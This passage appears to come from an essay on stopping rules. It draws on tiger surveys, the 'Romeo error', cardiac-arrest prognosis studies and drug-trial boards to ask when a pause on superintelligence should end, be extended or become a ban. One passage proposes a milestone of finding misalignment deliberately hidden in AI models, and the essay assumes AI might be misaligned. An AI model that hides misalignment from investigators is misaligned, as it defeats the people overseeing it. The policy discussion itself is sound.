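Conservationists have the extra problem that they may not know whether the species they are protecting is still there. If nobody has seen a tiger in a reserve for years, managers can keep protecting the reserve, spend the money on looking for tigers, or give up and help another species. In *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species* (2008), Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues found the best sequence of these actions, using a method for making decisions without knowing the true state of things.

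For the Sumatran tiger, managers should protect the reserve for 12 years after the last sighting. If they haven't seen a tiger by then, they should spend the whole budget on searching for three years, and give up if the search fails. A sighting at any point restarts the 12 years. These periods depend on how valuable the species is, how easy it is to detect and how likely it is to die out.

Eve McDonald-Madden, one of the researchers, was surprised by how long managers should keep going without seeing a tiger, according to *Decision Point #23* (2008), the magazine of AEDA, an Australian research group that led the work. Managers should protect the tigers first, because searching does nothing to keep them alive. They should search just before giving up, when the result is most likely to change what they do.

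People made both possible mistakes with the Tasmanian tiger. They protected it for too short a time, then kept looking for decades after there was any reasonable chance of finding one. Hugh Possingham, another of the researchers, thinks they should have protected it for at least 20 years after the last sighting. AEDA suggests the search went on so long because nobody wants to admit that a species is gone.

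### Giving up too early

When people give up, they often destroy the evidence that would have shown they were wrong. Among patients whose hearts are restarted by doctors but who later die in hospital, most die after someone decides to limit or withdraw life support. Their deaths appear to confirm that the outlook was hopeless, and doctors learn to make the same prediction about the next patient.

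Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients might have recovered. They studied 2,391 people treated at one American centre who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 620 woke up and left hospital, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome. The other 1,431 died either after withdrawal of life support or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The true recovery rate with full treatment would be 26 percent if none of those 1,431 could have recovered and 86 percent if all of them could have.

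To narrow this down, 38 international experts reviewed the 1,431 deaths in small groups and estimated each patient's chance of recovery if life support had continued.

| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought so | All the experts thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of patients | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

These figures don't mean that 64 percent of the patients could have lived. Most of the estimates were very low, and the experts knew that the patients had died. Nobody can check the estimates, because the patients didn't get the treatment. But the experts disagreed about almost half the patients at the 1 percent threshold, so whether a family saw any hope could have depended on which expert they met.

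More reassuring evidence comes from hospitals in Germany. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients who were still in a coma after three days and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Doctors had used four kinds of test, including brain-wave recordings and checks of eye reflexes. None of the 16 patients with bad results on at least two tests by day 14 had a good outcome.

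Sixteen patients is a small sample, compatible on its own with a recovery rate of up to about 17 percent. But studies in South Korea and Italy, where doctors did not withdraw life support, found the same pattern. Goetze and colleagues also checked the patients they had excluded because life support ended early. Their test results were no better than those of patients who did poorly with continued care, so there was little sign that doctors had given up on people who would have recovered.

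The timing of the tests mattered. Of the patients with one bad result in the first week, 5 of 18 went on to do well, as did 1 of 15 with two or more. Using a patient's first eye-reflex test instead of the latest one raised the share of recovering patients who looked hopeless from 3 to 18 percent. Doctors can sometimes identify hopeless cases reliably, but only if they wait, repeat the tests and use more than one kind. Even then, they will identify only some of them, because the two-test rule picked out fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly.

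In conservation, assuming that a species is extinct can cause its extinction, because officials may stop protecting the habitat that any survivors need. The ornithologist Nigel Collar called this the Romeo error, after Shakespeare's Romeo, who kills himself because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead.

People can also abandon a species they know is alive. In *Who Lives, and Who Dies* (Gilman, 2018), the biologist Mike Scott recalls surveying Hawaii's forest birds for the US government from 1974. Some species were down to 20 birds or fewer, and his team suggested breeding them in captivity. Everyone replied that they didn't know enough to save the birds, and the government never followed through. Several of the species are now extinct or probably extinct.

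In 1984 Scott moved to California to work on the condor. Nobody knew how to save it either, but the government tried, and the population recovered to several hundred. This is only one comparison, and the condor got far more money than the Hawaiian birds would have needed or received. Still, not knowing how to save the birds turned out to be a poor reason for not starting.

### Giving up too late

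A sunk cost is money or effort that people have already spent and can't get back. In the first example, researchers have spent 22 by the end of year 11, and another year is expected to cost slightly more than it gains. The 22 is gone whether or not they continue, so it shouldn't affect the decision, but the 11 years of failure should, because they are evidence about whether the problem is solvable. People who hate to waste what they have spent may treat the spending as a reason to continue and ignore the evidence.

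Sunk costs could distort the decision about when to end a pause, in either direction. Officials who had defended the pause for ten years might want a few more so that the sacrifice would not have been for nothing. Companies that had kept expensive data centres ready throughout might press for a launch to avoid wasting what they had spent.

Officials are also easier to blame for ending a pause than for extending one. If an official ends a pause and a catastrophe follows, survivors will know who made the decision. If the official extends the pause by a year, people will die of diseases that AI might have cured, but nobody will know which of them, if any, AI would have saved. This could keep a pause going after it has stopped being worthwhile, as Bostrom fears.

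It helps to set a stopping rule in advance, before people have spent anything or have a decision to defend, but that is also when they know least. In drug trials, the rule is therefore non-binding, and an independent board can overrule it, ideally giving reasons that others can examine.

### What would count as progress?

The belief formula counts anything short of a full solution as failure, so learning from it is slower than learning from milestones. Suppose a government decides before a delay that, within two years, investigators should be able to find nearly all the misalignment that another team has deliberately hidden in AI models. Suppose also, for illustration, that research that will eventually succeed has an 80 percent chance of reaching this milestone, and research that won't has a 30 percent chance.

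If the chance of eventual success was 50 percent at the start, missing the milestone lowers it to 22 percent and reaching it raises it to 73 percent. In the first example, two years without a full solution would lower the chance only to 40 percent. The milestone is useful only if research that will eventually fail would usually miss it.

One missed milestone shouldn't be enough to end a delay. The board that stopped LUME-Lung 2 had extrapolated from a trend that soon changed, and progress in alignment research could also be slow for a year and then pick up. The judges could adapt the drug-trial question that avoids assuming how well the drug works, and ask how often researchers who were going to only just solve alignment by the deadline would have made this little progress by now. They would have to use their judgement, because nobody has records of similar projects from which to calculate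 the answer.

The judges would also need to check that the research had actually happened. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues distinguish a trial that shows a drug doesn't work from one that can't answer the question. A trial of an HIV vaccine in more than 5,400 people did answer the question, finding that the vaccine reduced infections by only 6 percent, which could easily have been chance. A trial of blood thinners for mild COVID-19 ended because only 5 of 558 patients had become seriously ill or died, far fewer than the investigators expected and too few to compare the treatments.

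A delay could fail in the same way as the COVID-19 trial. Companies might stop building stronger models but move their safety researchers to other products, or governments might not fund any research. Alignment would still be unsolved when the delay ended, but people would have learned almost nothing about whether it could be solved.

### Who should judge?

Most people who know enough to judge when to stop have a stake in the answer. Companies make money by launching. Safety researchers and the officials who enforce the delay might lose their funding if it ended. Drug companies have a similar conflict of interest, which is why an outside board usually reviews the results partway through a trial.

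METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is an early example of outside judgement, but Anthropic could have vetoed it. A board that decides when a delay ends would need access that companies can't withdraw and the right to publish its findings.

It would also need several members with different views. The cardiac experts often disagreed about the same patient, and experts on alignment disagree much more, so the government would have to decide beforehand how to combine their opinions. Requiring unanimity to launch would let one pessimist block the launch forever, and requiring it to extend the delay would let one optimist end the delay. A reasonable compromise might be to require a large majority to launch and a smaller one to extend the delay, because a launch is much harder to reverse.

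### If the delay fails

If the delay ends and researchers have done the work but still can't show that they have solved alignment, the government can allow a launch, extend the delay, or ban superintelligence permanently.

The argument for launching is that an AI system might be aligned even though nobody can prove it. In the earlier example of an unreliable test, building was worthwhile even after the system failed, when the chance of alignment was only 22 percent, because never building had such a low value. People who are old or ill might accept even worse odds. Launching could also make sense if the pause is about to collapse and a less careful rival would otherwise build first.

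But this argument depends heavily on how good life would be without superintelligence, and a failed delay is evidence that the chance of alignment is low. A government that always intended to launch on the deadline should also admit that the delay provided research time and some extra years of life but did not guarantee safety.

Plan A allows for an extension, which is most attractive if researchers have been reaching their milestones or have tried only a few approaches. Wu's model also gives them a reason to revisit approaches they dropped.

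How long an extension is worthwhile depends on the alternative. In the first example, the yearly cost of 2 could include the benefits of AI that people miss while they wait. If the alternative is a permanent ban, they would miss those benefits anyway, so the only added cost of extending is the research. If that costs 0.1 a year, the government should continue until the chance that the problem is solvable falls to 0.5 percent, which takes about 26 years instead of 11. So someone who would never accept a launch without proof of safety should be very slow to give up on the research.

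The argument against extending is that waiting may become unsafe, because in Gan's model agreements between countries get harder to keep as computing power grows. An extension that relies on the same methods and inspectors may only delay a launch until conditions are worse.

A lasting ban makes the most sense if people conclude that alignment is impossible or that nobody will ever be able to verify it. The halt MIRI wants is close to a lasting ban, although governments could eventually lift it.

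A ban would have to survive every future government, and each year some country might break it. With a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 years and a 37 percent chance of lasting 100. Even a ban that eventually failed could give people several more decades of life, but they would go without the benefits of AI while it lasted. If alignment is solvable, a ban that also ended alignment research would be a Romeo error (giving up too early on something that could be saved), and nobody would be working on the problem to discover the mistake.

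Before choosing a ban, a government could do as the tiger managers did and spend a few years testing whether the alignment problem is hopeless. Researchers could try the approaches they had neglected, and outsiders could check the supposed proofs of impossibility. If the government then imposed a ban, it could keep funding a modest amount of the safest alignment research.

If research continues, a ban and an extension differ mainly in what happens when the judges can't agree. An extension ends on its expiry date unless someone renews it, while a ban continues unless someone lifts it. Letting the pause continue is the safer default, because people can still launch later but can't undo a launch. However, this default could make a temporary pause permanent without anyone deciding that it should be. To guard against that, a government could require each renewal to name the approaches researchers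 will try next and the results that would persuade the government to stop.
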